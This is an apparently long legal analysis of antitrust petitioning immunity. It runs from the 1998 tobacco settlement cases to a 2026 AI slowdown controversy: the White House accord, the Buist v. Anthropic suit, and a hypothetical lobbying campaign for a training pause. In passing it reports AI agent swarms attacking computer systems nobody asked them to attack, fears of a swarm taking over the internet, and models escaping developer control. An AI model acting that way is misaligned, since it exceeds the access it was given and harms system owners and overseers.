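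A lone halt may achieve little. If one of Washington's hundred regulars had refused new cases in 1983, that lawyer would have lost most of a year's income with little effect on the city. A developer that stops alone may lose customers and researchers to companies that keep going. It can limit these losses by stopping only the work it considers most dangerous, or by setting a date to reconsider. It should decide whether to stop without promises from its competitors. If it privately tells them that it will stop only if they do, and they accept, the four companies have made an agreement that petitioning immunity does not cover.

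Developers who think that only a joint halt would work can ask government to order one, or ask Congress for an antitrust exemption before they stop. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have already approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. As the title indicates, the administration suspected them of trying to protect their own position. Petitioning immunity covers the request even if that suspicion is correct, but an unsuccessful request does not permit the companies to stop together.

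## Rivals who sign an agreement with government: the 1998 tobacco settlement

In the cases discussed so far, competitors asked for a restraint and officials decided whether to impose it. In November 1998, the four largest American cigarette makers instead negotiated a restraint with 46 states in a contract that both sides signed, the Master Settlement Agreement. Cigarette wholesalers sued, claiming that the contract had created a cartel. In the Third Circuit's *A.D. Bedell Wholesale Company, Inc. v. Philip Morris Incorporated* (2001), Judge Anthony Scirica held that the wholesalers had described an antitrust violation but that petitioning immunity protected the companies.

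### A deal that Congress had refused

Starting in 1994, states sued Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. The four companies sold 98 percent of the cigarettes in the United States. The states accused them of hiding the dangers of tobacco for decades and of marketing it to children. By October 1996, sixteen states had sued them.

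In June 1997 the companies and the state attorneys general jointly asked Congress to enact a comprehensive settlement. The companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years and accept federal regulation. In return they wanted protection from many lawsuits and an antitrust exemption that would let them act together to carry out the settlement. Congress rejected the proposal in the spring of 1998, along with a more expensive one from Senator John McCain that had no antitrust exemption.

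The companies and the attorneys general kept negotiating without Congress. They signed a contract that November in which the companies agreed to pay about $200 billion over 25 years and accept limits on advertising, including a ban on cartoons, and the states agreed to drop their suits. The four states that did not sign had already settled separately. Twenty smaller manufacturers joined later. The contract contained no antitrust exemption, and the attorneys general could not have granted one from federal law.

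### What it cost to sell more cigarettes

The wholesalers objected mainly to how the contract divided the payments. Each of the four large companies paid in proportion to its share of their combined sales. The base amount for 2001 was $5 billion, so a company with 33 percent of those sales would owe $150 million more than one with 30 percent, before adjustments.

A smaller company that joined the settlement paid nothing as long as it kept roughly to its old market share. If it grew beyond that, it owed about 19 cents on each extra pack. Suppose, using invented figures, that such a company sells 100 million packs a year at $1.00 each, and each pack costs 75 cents to make. It could sell 150 million by cutting its price to 95 cents.

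| | Profit without the settlement | Profit under the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the price at $1.00 and sell 100 million packs | $25 million | $25 million |
| Cut the price to 95 cents and sell 150 million packs | $30 million | $20.5 million |

Without the settlement, the company gains $5 million by cutting its price. Under the settlement, it owes $9.5 million on the extra 50 million packs, so the price cut leaves it $4.5 million worse off. It will do better to keep its price the same or raise it when the large companies raise theirs.

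The contract encouraged each state to pass an escrow law for companies that stayed out of the settlement. Under these laws, the companies had to deposit about 27 cents a pack in 2001, rising to 36 cents by 2007. They would get the money back after twenty years if the state had won nothing from them in court. At the 2001 rate, a newcomer that made $10 million on 50 million packs would have to deposit $13.5 million.

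States had a strong reason to pass these laws. If the large companies lost 10 percent of the market to outsiders, their payments to the states could fall by as much as 24 percent. A state expecting $100 million might then receive only $76 million, but it could avoid the cut by passing and enforcing an escrow law. The contract stated that such a law should neutralise the cost advantage of companies that had not settled.

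### Why the wholesalers had described a violation

The wholesalers bought directly from the large companies, so *Illinois Brick* did not stop them from claiming damages. They said the companies could have paid for the settlement by charging 19 cents more a pack. Instead the companies raised the wholesale price by 45 cents within days of the deal and by another 31 cents over the next fourteen months. Competitors would normally undercut such increases, but the wholesalers said the settlement had made that too expensive.

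Scirica accepted that this described an agreement to limit output. The contract set no prices or quotas, but it penalised growth, and a company that cannot profit from growth has little reason to cut its price. He did not decide whether the per se rule or the rule of reason applied. At this early stage, he had to take the wholesalers' allegations as true.

The economics are less clear than this part of his opinion suggests. For the four large companies, the payments worked much like a tax on each pack, and companies that pay the same tax can still undercut one another. The charges on smaller companies are better evidence of a cartel, because they protected the large ones from the competitors most likely to offer cheap cigarettes. But Scirica noted newspaper reports from May 2001 that new discount brands had entered the market despite these charges, some by accepting lower profits and others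 by not paying into escrow.

### Immune for petitioning, but not for state action

Scirica then treated the settlement as a form of petitioning. The immunity had covered lawsuits since *California Motor Transport*, and other courts had extended it to related steps, such as letters threatening to sue. He saw no reason to treat a settlement with government differently. In 1987 the Seventh Circuit had protected two Chicago taxi companies that dropped their suits against the city in exchange for an ordinance in their favour. The wholesalers argued that the cigarette makers wanted a cartel and the states wanted a share of the proceeds, but motives did not matter under *Noerr*.

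The companies also claimed state-action immunity, which protects restraints that a state itself imposes, but Scirica rejected that claim. Under *California Retail Liquor Dealers Association v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), a restraint carried out by private firms is immune only if the state has a clear policy in favour of it and actively supervises it. In *Midcal*, California had made wine producers' prices binding on wholesalers but never checked whether the prices were reasonable, so the arrangement had no immunity.

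The tobacco settlement met the first condition, because officials had announced their aims publicly and all three branches of state government had helped carry them out. It failed the second because the states had no power to object when the companies raised their prices, although they could inspect the companies' records for seven years and could ask a court to punish a company that broke the advertising rules.

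The opinion's two immunity rulings are hard to reconcile. To deny state-action immunity, Scirica attributed the wholesalers' injury to what the companies did after the settlement took effect, not to any further act by the states. But under *Allied Tube*, a restraint that results directly from private action gets no petitioning immunity, as he had acknowledged a few pages earlier. He explained in a footnote that petitioning immunity covers a wider range of government acts than state-action immunity does. For example, it protects people who obtain a law later held unconstitutional, because they should not have to predict what a court will decide. That reasoning supports immunity when government acts improperly, but it doesn't explain why petitioners should be immune for harm caused by their own pricing.

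A narrower reading of the case avoids most of this difficulty. The companies were immune for obtaining the payment formula and the escrow laws, and for the effects of both on the market. If they had met secretly and agreed on the 45-cent increase, that agreement would have been a separate private act, like the price-cutting in *Pennington*. Wholesalers accused them of fixing prices through the 1990s. In *Williamson Oil v. Philip Morris* (2003), the Eleventh Circuit ruled for the companies because the wholesalers had too little evidence of an agreement, not because the companies were immune.

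### Whether a signed contract is still a request

In its first Supreme Court brief, the American Antitrust Institute (2001) urged the Court to review the decision, objecting that Scirica had protected more than the companies' petitioning. The Cato Institute, which had supported the wholesalers, called the settlement a massive conspiracy and argued that neither immunity protects private parties who join a state in something the state has no power to do (*A.D. Bedell Wholesale Co. v. Philip Morris*). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2002, according to NAAG, the association of state attorneys general.

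Signing a contract with government differs from making a request. The railroads in *Noerr* gave up none of their own freedom to compete when they asked for a truck weight limit. The cigarette makers accepted terms that changed how they and their competitors would do business, and those terms took effect because the companies signed. The states were not neutral regulators, since they stood to lose money if the companies lost sales to manufacturers outside the agreement.

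Still, immunity would be of little use if it ended once the parties signed an agreement. A company could offer terms to an attorney general but could not safely accept any, and a state with a good case against a whole industry would have to fight every suit to the end. As the Supreme Court recognised in the billboard case, when a petition succeeds, officials have usually agreed to what the petitioner asked. The attorneys general could have refused the cigarette makers' terms and gone to trial.

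The protection depends heavily on who the other party is. Two private companies that settle a lawsuit with each other can still violate antitrust law, as the Supreme Court held in *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), a drug patent case. Even a decree negotiated with government does not protect everything done under it. In *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979), the Court said that a consent judgment, a settlement that a judge enters as a court order, does not excuse a defendant who violates the rights of outsiders. Scirica distinguished that case because it concerned what private parties did years after their settlement. That distinction is not very convincing, because the wholesalers were also complaining about prices charged after a settlement.

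On balance, Scirica was right to protect the negotiations and the payment formula, because the states had real lawsuits to settle, courts entered the settlement as binding judgments, and most legislatures passed laws to carry it out. A deal with fewer of these features would have a weaker claim to protection.

### New York's importers and California's smokers

After *Bedell*, some opponents of the settlement sued state officials instead of the companies. In a later Third Circuit case, the plaintiffs sued Pennsylvania's attorney general and secretary of revenue. In *Freedom Holdings v. Spitzer* (2004), importers of cheap cigarettes asked a court to stop New York officials from enforcing the escrow law and a related law against cigarettes whose makers had not complied with the escrow law.

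The Second Circuit let the importers' suit proceed. Judge Ralph Winter said that if tobacco executives had made such an arrangement without the states, they would have been discussing prison sentences with their lawyers. Like Scirica, he saw that nobody in government was supervising the companies' prices. Petitioning immunity could not protect New York, because it covers people who ask for a law, and the importers were challenging the law itself. At trial, however, the importers failed to prove the cartel they had alleged, and the Second Circuit affirmed New York's victory in 2010.

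A class action by California smokers ended much sooner. The Ninth Circuit affirmed its dismissal, holding that petitioning immunity covers "the act of negotiating a settlement with a state entity", according to FindLaw's *Sanders v. Brown* (2007). The court also went further than the Third Circuit by treating the settlement and the laws that followed as acts of the state itself, so California did not have to show that it supervised the companies' prices. The California Attorney General's *Brief of Attorney General Brown in Opposition* (2008) described the escrow account as a reserve for manufacturers that had not settled their liabilities. The Supreme Court declined to hear the smokers' case in May 2008.

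The Third and Ninth Circuits agree that companies are immune for negotiating a settlement with a state, but they disagree about whether the state must supervise what the companies do next. The Ninth Circuit's approach respects a state's decisions but gives customers little protection when officials set up a market and then ignore the prices. The trial in the Second Circuit suggests that courts can better handle doubtful cartel claims by examining what happened in the market.

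### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk's SpaceX, whose AI business some reports call xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The one-page document provides for four layers of checks on the companies, including outside audits and supervision by independent board members, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The accord mentions possible future laws or regulations, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that it was only a start.

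The accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review its compliance. The commitments remain voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

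The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the White House said the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". None of the published commitments limits how powerful a model may be, when a company may train or release it, or what the company may charge.

The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), so a company that misses a deadline breaks no law. It does not closely resemble the tobacco settlement, in which the cigarette makers owed money under a contract that courts could enforce and the states gave up lawsuits in return. The AI companies settled no lawsuit, and no judge or legislature approved their promises.

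Legally, the accord most resembles a private agreement made with officials present. It creates little antitrust risk at present, because six companies that each hire an auditor have not agreed to produce less. The risk would be greater if they all chose the same auditor and agreed to refuse all others, or if they turned their separate internal standards into a common limit on what any of them may release.

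### If the next commitment limited training

Suppose the task force meets the six companies again in February and asks them not to train models more powerful than their current ones until July. Each company agrees in front of the others, and the White House announces the result that evening. Customers who have to wait for better models then sue the companies for damages.

Petitioning immunity would protect anything the companies had said to persuade the White House to propose the limit, but probably not their promises to observe it. The companies could cite *Bedell* and argue that they had negotiated the limit with government, as the cigarette makers had. But Scirica himself wrote that "passive government approval is insufficient", and the White House in this example only proposes a limit and welcomes the companies' consent. No official has ordered anything, so a court could not attribute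 the harm to a government act.

A better comparison is *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940). During the Depression, major oil companies agreed to buy surplus gasoline from independent refiners to keep the surplus from driving down prices. The companies said federal officials had known about the plan and encouraged it as part of the government's recovery programme. The Supreme Court said that officials who had "winked at them or tacitly approved them" could not make the purchases immune. Congress had set a procedure for approving such plans, which the companies had not followed.

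The companies might also argue that they had promised one another nothing, since each had answered only the White House. That defence would be weak if each had agreed because it heard the others agree. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy in *Interstate Circuit* even though the film distributors had replied separately to a single cinema manager.

Andrew Ferguson, a vice chair of the task force, attended the December meeting. He had chaired the FTC when it supported the states in the Texas coal case, but the presence of an antitrust official would not remove the companies' antitrust risk. An administration that asked for a training limit would be unlikely to prosecute the companies for accepting it, but customers and state attorneys general could still sue, and a later administration might take a different view.

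The companies would have more protection if the limit settled a real government lawsuit. Several AI agents have broken into outside computer systems. Suppose the Justice Department sued the six companies over such break-ins, and they settled by agreeing to a limit on training that a federal judge approved and could enforce. *Bedell* and *Sanders* would then support immunity for both the negotiations and the limit, although both cases concerned states and the *Broadcast Music* warning about outsiders would still apply. Protection would also depend on who chose the limit. If the judge's order specified the largest training run any company could carry out, the companies could say that government had imposed the restraint. If the order only told them to agree on a suitable size among themselves, customers could treat the number they chose as a private output restriction.

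## The 2026 lawsuit over an alleged AI slowdown agreement: Buist v. Anthropic

Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California eleven days before the companies signed the White House accord. In *Buist v. Anthropic* (No. 3:26-cv-10693), they allege that the companies agreed to improve their models more slowly than they would have under competition. The companies' leaders had spent the summer of 2026 asking government to help slow AI development, so the court will have to separate those requests from anything the companies agreed to do themselves.

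### What the subscribers claim

The plaintiffs live in Florida and California and pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They want to represent everyone in the country who pays for any of these services. They say their subscriptions will be worth less if the services improve more slowly, and they ask for treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

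The plaintiffs' complaint relies almost entirely on executives' public statements. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint contains no internal documents, meeting minutes or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs allege that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

The subscribers do not claim that the companies' safety fears are fake. They do not need to, because *Professional Engineers* rules out safety as an excuse for a private restraint. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, seems to share the fears. Huamani quotes him warning that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety.

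News outlets do not appear to have reported any ruling in the case by early December 2026. The slowdown agreement is still only an allegation, though anyone can check the public statements the allegation is based on.

### From a petition to "Dario is right"

In June 2026 Anthropic published an essay on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems design their own successors. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the company as saying it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a similar appeal the same month, calling for an international organisation that could slow AI development when necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

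In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies, including Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warned that automated research might advance AI faster than people could understand or control it, and that each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not ask for a stop or a pause. Altman said on 29 July that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

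Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had advanced much faster since the summer because AI was increasingly building AI. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what the others did. Second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". He warned that some of this coordination was "legally challenging" and would need government support. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.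 He said he was not proposing to halt training.

Altman replied the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's co-founder and chair, also publicly agreed. On 14 September Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

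*The Buist lawsuit credibly argues* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a commentary written by ChatGPT, says the subscribers allege that a working group of the companies had existed since July. It also cites a WIRED report that OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether an industry-wide slowdown might violate antitrust law. Lehane's confirmation is better evidence that the companies were in contact, but it does not connect SpaceXAI to the talks or show that the companies agreed on how fast to improve their models.

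### Requests, opinions, invitations and agreements

The complaint presents these events as one story, but *Pennington* requires a court to take them one at a time.

| What happened or allegedly happened | What kind of act it is | Does petitioning immunity cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Employees ask the US government to help control the pace of AI | Request to government | Yes |
| Amodei asks for regulation and an antitrust waiver | Request to government | Yes |
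| OpenAI asks members of Congress whether a joint slowdown is legal | Request to government | Probably |
| Amodei argues that AI should advance more slowly | Public advocacy | He needs no immunity for an opinion |
| Amodei proposes that companies coordinate limits | Invitation to rivals | Probably not, unless he meant only limits that government would approve |
| Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorse the essay | Public advocacy, or acceptance of the invitation | Not if they accepted a private limit |
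| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind hold talks | Private contact | Only for the part that prepared a request to government |
| The four companies agree to improve their models more slowly | Alleged private agreement | No |

Amodei's essay is the hardest item to classify because it addresses government, the public and his competitors at once. The subscribers' lawyer would cite the passage about companies coordinating limits, while Anthropic's lawyer would cite the warning that some coordination needs government support and argue that Amodei was inviting competitors to join him in seeking permission.

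Even the July statement has a little of this mixture. In the shared text, the signers only make a request of the US government, but they could also add their own comments. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved. His company is not a defendant, and his comment hardly commits the other 1,170 signers to anything, but it shows how easily a private proposal can be attached to a petition.

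An invitation that nobody accepts does not violate section 1, although the FTC can sometimes challenge one under the FTC Act. In 2006 it accused Valassis, which printed newspaper coupon inserts, of using a conference call with stock analysts to invite its only major competitor to end a price war. Valassis settled. Private plaintiffs cannot sue under the FTC Act, so the subscribers must prove that at least one competitor accepted.

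### Did anyone accept?

The subscribers' best precedent on this point is *Interstate Circuit*, in which film distributors had gone along with a cinema manager's plan. Amodei put one proposal to his main competitors at the same time, each could see that the others had received it, and three endorsed his essay within hours. Their endorsements were public, but an agreement made in public can still be unlawful.

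The subscribers can add that none of the companies wanted to slow down alone. Their employees had said so in July, and Anthropic had said in June that it expected to slow down if others did. A company in that position needs some assurance about its competitors before it acts, and the subscribers say the replies of 12 September provided it. A court could treat a slowdown that none of them would have risked alone as a plus factor.

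The companies will answer that the replies promised much less than this. Altman wrote that giving independent evaluators employee-like access was "a great idea, and we will do the same" (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). That was his only definite promise, and a company that lets inspectors in can still release models as fast as it likes. Musk promised nothing. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also supported the essay (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*), yet the subscribers did not sue Microsoft. If Nadella's endorsement was only an opinion, Musk's three-word reply probably was too.

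The film distributors had also imposed the restrictions that the cinema manager asked for, so the Supreme Court had matching conduct to explain. The asset managers in the Texas coal case had likewise done more than make public pledges. The AI subscribers can point to matching statements by the companies, but their case would be much stronger if they could also point to training runs or releases that several of the companies postponed for no good reason of their own.

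The complaint also relies on the companies' evident worry about antitrust law. According to Stan, it treats Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait as proof that they meant to go ahead anyway. The first inference is weak because people ask for permission before doing something at least as often as they ask while already doing it, and a careful lawyer would tell any company to ask before discussing the pace of development with a competitor.

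The second inference depends on what Altman meant. In the full sentence, as Huamani quotes it, Altman says that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption or legislation "to begin the work of providing this confidence". He had just welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements. The natural reading is that OpenAI would immediately start reassuring people about safety, which it could do through evaluators and published tests without agreeing with anyone on pace. But a jury could read the sentence less generously if OpenAI's files showed that the work already under way with Anthropic and Google DeepMind included release dates.

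On the public evidence, the claim against SpaceXAI looks weak. Lehane did not mention the company, and its interests seem to conflict with those of its alleged partners. The Information reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had lobbied for government reviews of AI models to cover lagging competitors such as Meta and SpaceXAI. Some of those competitors wanted the reviews to focus on Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models were considered the most capable. The claim against the other three companies is stronger, because a judge could reasonably think that weeks of private talks followed by public endorsements make an agreement plausible. In *Twombly*, the Supreme Court required only plausibility at this stage. If the judge lets the case continue, the subscribers can ask for the emails and agendas from those talks, which should show whether the three companies discussed anything more than safety tests.

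### What immunity can do for the companies

The subscribers have designed their case to avoid petitioning immunity. They accept that the companies may ask government for regulation or an antitrust exemption, and object only to the "shortcut" of agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". If they prove such an agreement, the companies would find it very difficult under *Trial Lawyers* to defend it as part of a lobbying campaign.

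But the companies can argue that the complaint contains little besides petitions to government. The July statement is a request to the US government. The September essay asks for regulation of every American developer, and for a waiver. When Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", he repeated the title of the July petition, as supporters of a political campaign do. On this view, any agreement among the four companies was about what government should do, like the railroads' agreement about truck weights in *Noerr*.

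The companies can also point out that the subscribers accept their right to request an exemption but offer the request as evidence of guilt. A company that asked for permission would then be worse off than one that said nothing, and officials would hear less about what the industry was considering.

This argument should limit how a court uses the evidence, but it probably won't end the case. Under *Pennington*'s footnote 3, a judge may still admit some evidence of lobbying. A request for a waiver is very weak evidence that the companies had already made an agreement, and it could easily make jurors think they had something to hide. A judge would have good reason to give it almost no weight, or to keep it from the jury. The replies to Amodei and the private talks are different, because they may include promises between competitors.

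In a letter of 4 September published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws also called on developers to work together, because they thought coordinated efforts to control the pace of AI were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The letter does not help the companies on immunity, since a few legislators cannot suspend a federal statute, and the approval of federal officials did not protect the oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum*. It helps them a little on the question of proof. If several executives endorsed coordination within eight days of a public appeal from legislators, they may have been responding to the legislators rather than to one another. The subscribers could reply that the letter was another invitation to coordinate.

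### What slower progress costs a subscriber

The subscribers' theory of harm is fairly conventional, since rivals can restrain trade by holding back quality as well as quantity. The subscribers bought directly from the companies, so *Illinois Brick* does not bar their claim. They may also quote Amodei's remark that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He was explaining why companies would be willing to take part, but if no company risks losing customers to a faster competitor, those customers have no better product to switch to.

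Felstead, writing before the lawsuit, thought that a formal agreement to pause could well fall under the per se rule, because the companies would be committing to supply less. He thought an arrangement would be easier to defend if each company signed a separate contract with an auditor that tested models and triggered pauses, although one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. He also noted that an effective pause needs firm commitments, notice to the other companies, verification and penalties for cheating, all of which a plaintiff would use to prove an agreement. Nobody has shown that the four defendants had any of these. This lack of evidence makes the alleged agreement harder to prove and makes it less likely that the companies slowed down because of it.

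The companies will also challenge the timing. The subscribers sued on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, and developers plan large training runs months ahead. Even if the companies made an agreement on 12 September, it could hardly have made any product noticeably worse by the time of the suit. An agreement made in July would have had more time to affect products, but the evidence for one is weaker.

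The subscribers would have to prove how much delay the agreement caused and what that delay cost them. In a hypothetical case, a better model arrives three months late, and each of 10 million subscribers would have valued the improvement at $4 a month. They have lost $120 million, or $360 million after trebling. If the developer would have spent two of those months fixing a safety problem anyway, the agreement caused only one month of delay, and the trebled award falls to $120 million. If a government review caused the remaining month, the subscribers get nothing.

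Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had withdrawn two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Under *Pennington*, the subscribers would have to separate delays caused by the government from any that the companies arranged themselves.

An injunction would be easier to obtain than damages, because the Clayton Act lets private plaintiffs seek one against a threatened loss. The subscribers would not have to put a price on the missing improvements. They would still have to prove that the companies made an agreement and that it threatened to hurt subscribers.

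### Asking for a law and asking for an exemption

The companies asked government for both a binding law, which would set limits on what every developer may do, and an antitrust exemption, which would let the developers agree on those limits among themselves.

According to Parekh, Amodei would prefer limits based on what a model can do. If a model could defeat common sandboxing (methods of confining it during tests), its developer would have to have its alignment certified before releasing it. Congress could put this rule in a statute, which would bind every developer, including those that never asked for it, without any of them needing a competitor's promise. Felstead similarly argues that companies obeying a statutory pause would not be conspiring with anyone, because the law would bind them.

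Congress could instead pass an exemption that let developers meet, agree on the rule and hold one another to it. The rule would then bind only the companies that joined, and they could change it whenever they chose unless Congress required an official's approval.

Petitioning immunity covers both requests because an official can refuse either one. Congress denied the cigarette makers the exemption they wanted, but no court suggested that they had broken the law by asking for it.

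But immunity for the request does not cover the conduct that the exemption would permit. A builder may lawfully apply for a permit but may not start work until the city grants it. AI developers likewise remain subject to section 1 until someone with the power to exempt them does so. The complaint says that no waiver exists, that Congress has passed no exemption, and that no agency has ordered the companies to slow down.

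The waiver Amodei requested might not have covered a slowdown, even if granted. He asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". A waiver in those words would protect meetings in which researchers compared dangerous test results, but it would be hard to apply to a promise to delay a release.

A waiver's protection also depends on who grants it. The Justice Department can tell companies that it does not intend to sue them, but customers and state attorneys general could still sue. Blocking those suits would take an act of Congress, or an agency using a power that Congress had given it. The department and the FTC have opened a joint inquiry into new guidance on cooperation between competitors, and Felstead suggests that the guidance could explain when a safety pause would fall under the rule of reason. That would reassure the companies' lawyers,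 but judges would not have to follow the guidance.

Altman was therefore right that OpenAI could do a lot without an exemption. It can invite evaluators in, publish its test results, lobby for a law and delay its own models. It can probably also share many safety findings with competitors, but it cannot safely promise them that it will slow down if they do.

### How officials responded

The federal government showed no interest in either request that September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said on 8 September that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Two days after Amodei's essay, President Trump called the idea a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed.

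At Georgetown University on 15 September, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson commented on the exemption. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he did not name Anthropic and said he was giving a personal opinion. When companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, he said, "all of my alarm bells go off". He thought the regulations would keep new competitors out and the exemption would let the established companies stop competing with one another.

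Trump wondered why the companies would ask for rules that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", whereas Ferguson thought the rules would protect them. Ferguson's theory fits antitrust history better, since established firms such as Columbia Outdoor have often benefited from limits they asked for. It also fits the lobbying to extend government reviews to Meta and SpaceXAI. Even if Ferguson is right, though, that does not weaken the companies' immunity under *Noerr*.

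Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for some of the most powerful companies in history. He expected them to use it to collude. Law360 reported that the administration dismissed the companies' bid for an exemption as "moat-digging".

These refusals also weaken a defence the companies might have tried. They can hardly say they slowed down in September because the administration wanted them to, when the president and two of his senior officials had publicly objected.

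### The November essay

In November Amodei asked for something legally simpler, a federal law that he outlined in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The law would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control the pace of the most advanced AI more generally. He still thought stopping or pausing AI development was neither possible nor desirable. He said Anthropic had already begun to follow parts of this framework, and described its steps as "voluntary and unilateral".

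He also described his earlier plan slightly differently. In September, the second step was for AI companies to coordinate standards and limits, with government support where the law required it. In his November summary, democratic governments and industry would "work together to govern the pace of AI". The lawsuit may or may not have prompted the change, but the new version is much easier to defend because it gives government a part in setting the pace and does not depend on promises between competitors.

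The November essay would not excuse an agreement Anthropic had already made. If the case reaches a jury, the messages the companies exchanged in August and September will matter far more than how Amodei described his plan after the subscribers sued.

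## A joint campaign for a legislated AI pause, step by step

Suppose three AI developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, want Congress to ban the largest training runs for 18 months. They compete for the same customers and together sell 70 percent of the subscriptions in their market. They start their campaign in January, the president signs the law in September, and the ban takes effect on 1 October. Real companies that wanted a legislated pause would face much the same decisions in much the same order.

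Since *Pennington* tells courts to judge each part of a scheme separately, the companies' lawyers have to do the same.

| Step | Legal position | Main case | Usual safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share legal arguments and draft a bill | Protected | *Noerr* | A lawyer attends and keeps to an agenda |
| Exchange data to support the bill | Unsettled for what the petition needs, exposed for future plans | *United States v. Container Corp.* | An outsider collects the data |
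| Testify | Protected | *Noerr* | No witness makes a conditional promise |
| Fund advertising | Protected | *Noerr* | The companies sign the advertisements |
| Agree to slow down while they wait | Exposed | *Trial Lawyers* | Each company decides alone |
| Comply with the law | Protected as far as the law requires | *Fisher v. Berkeley* | Each company takes its own legal advice |

### Legal arguments and a draft bill

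In January the companies' lawyers compare research on whether Congress can limit training, and start drafting. *Noerr* immunity covers this work, because immunity for a joint letter would achieve little if it did not cover the meeting where the signers agreed on the wording. The companies can also ask for a limit that suits them, as Columbia Outdoor did when it asked for billboard rules that favoured companies with signs already in place.

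The main risk is that people at the meeting will discuss matters beyond the joint request, such as prices or product plans. An antitrust lawyer will usually circulate an agenda, attend, stop any such discussion, and keep a short, accurate record. Firms can also reduce the risk by sending lawyers and policy staff instead of the executives who schedule releases, since people who do not set release dates cannot easily exchange promises about them.

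The companies may be unable to keep these discussions secret. Legal advice is normally privileged, but courts often refuse the privilege for a lawyer's lobbying advice. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), the Ninth Circuit gave some First Amendment protection to a ballot campaign's internal messages about strategy, but a litigant who shows enough need for them can still get them. Messages between competitors about when to release a model would have a much weaker claim to that protection.

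### The bill that Anthropic circulated

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's main terms. The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Independent evaluators would check the models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours.

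Anthropic needed no immunity to circulate its own bill, because a section 1 violation requires an agreement. If Alder, Birch and Cedar had written the same bill together, *Noerr* would have protected them.

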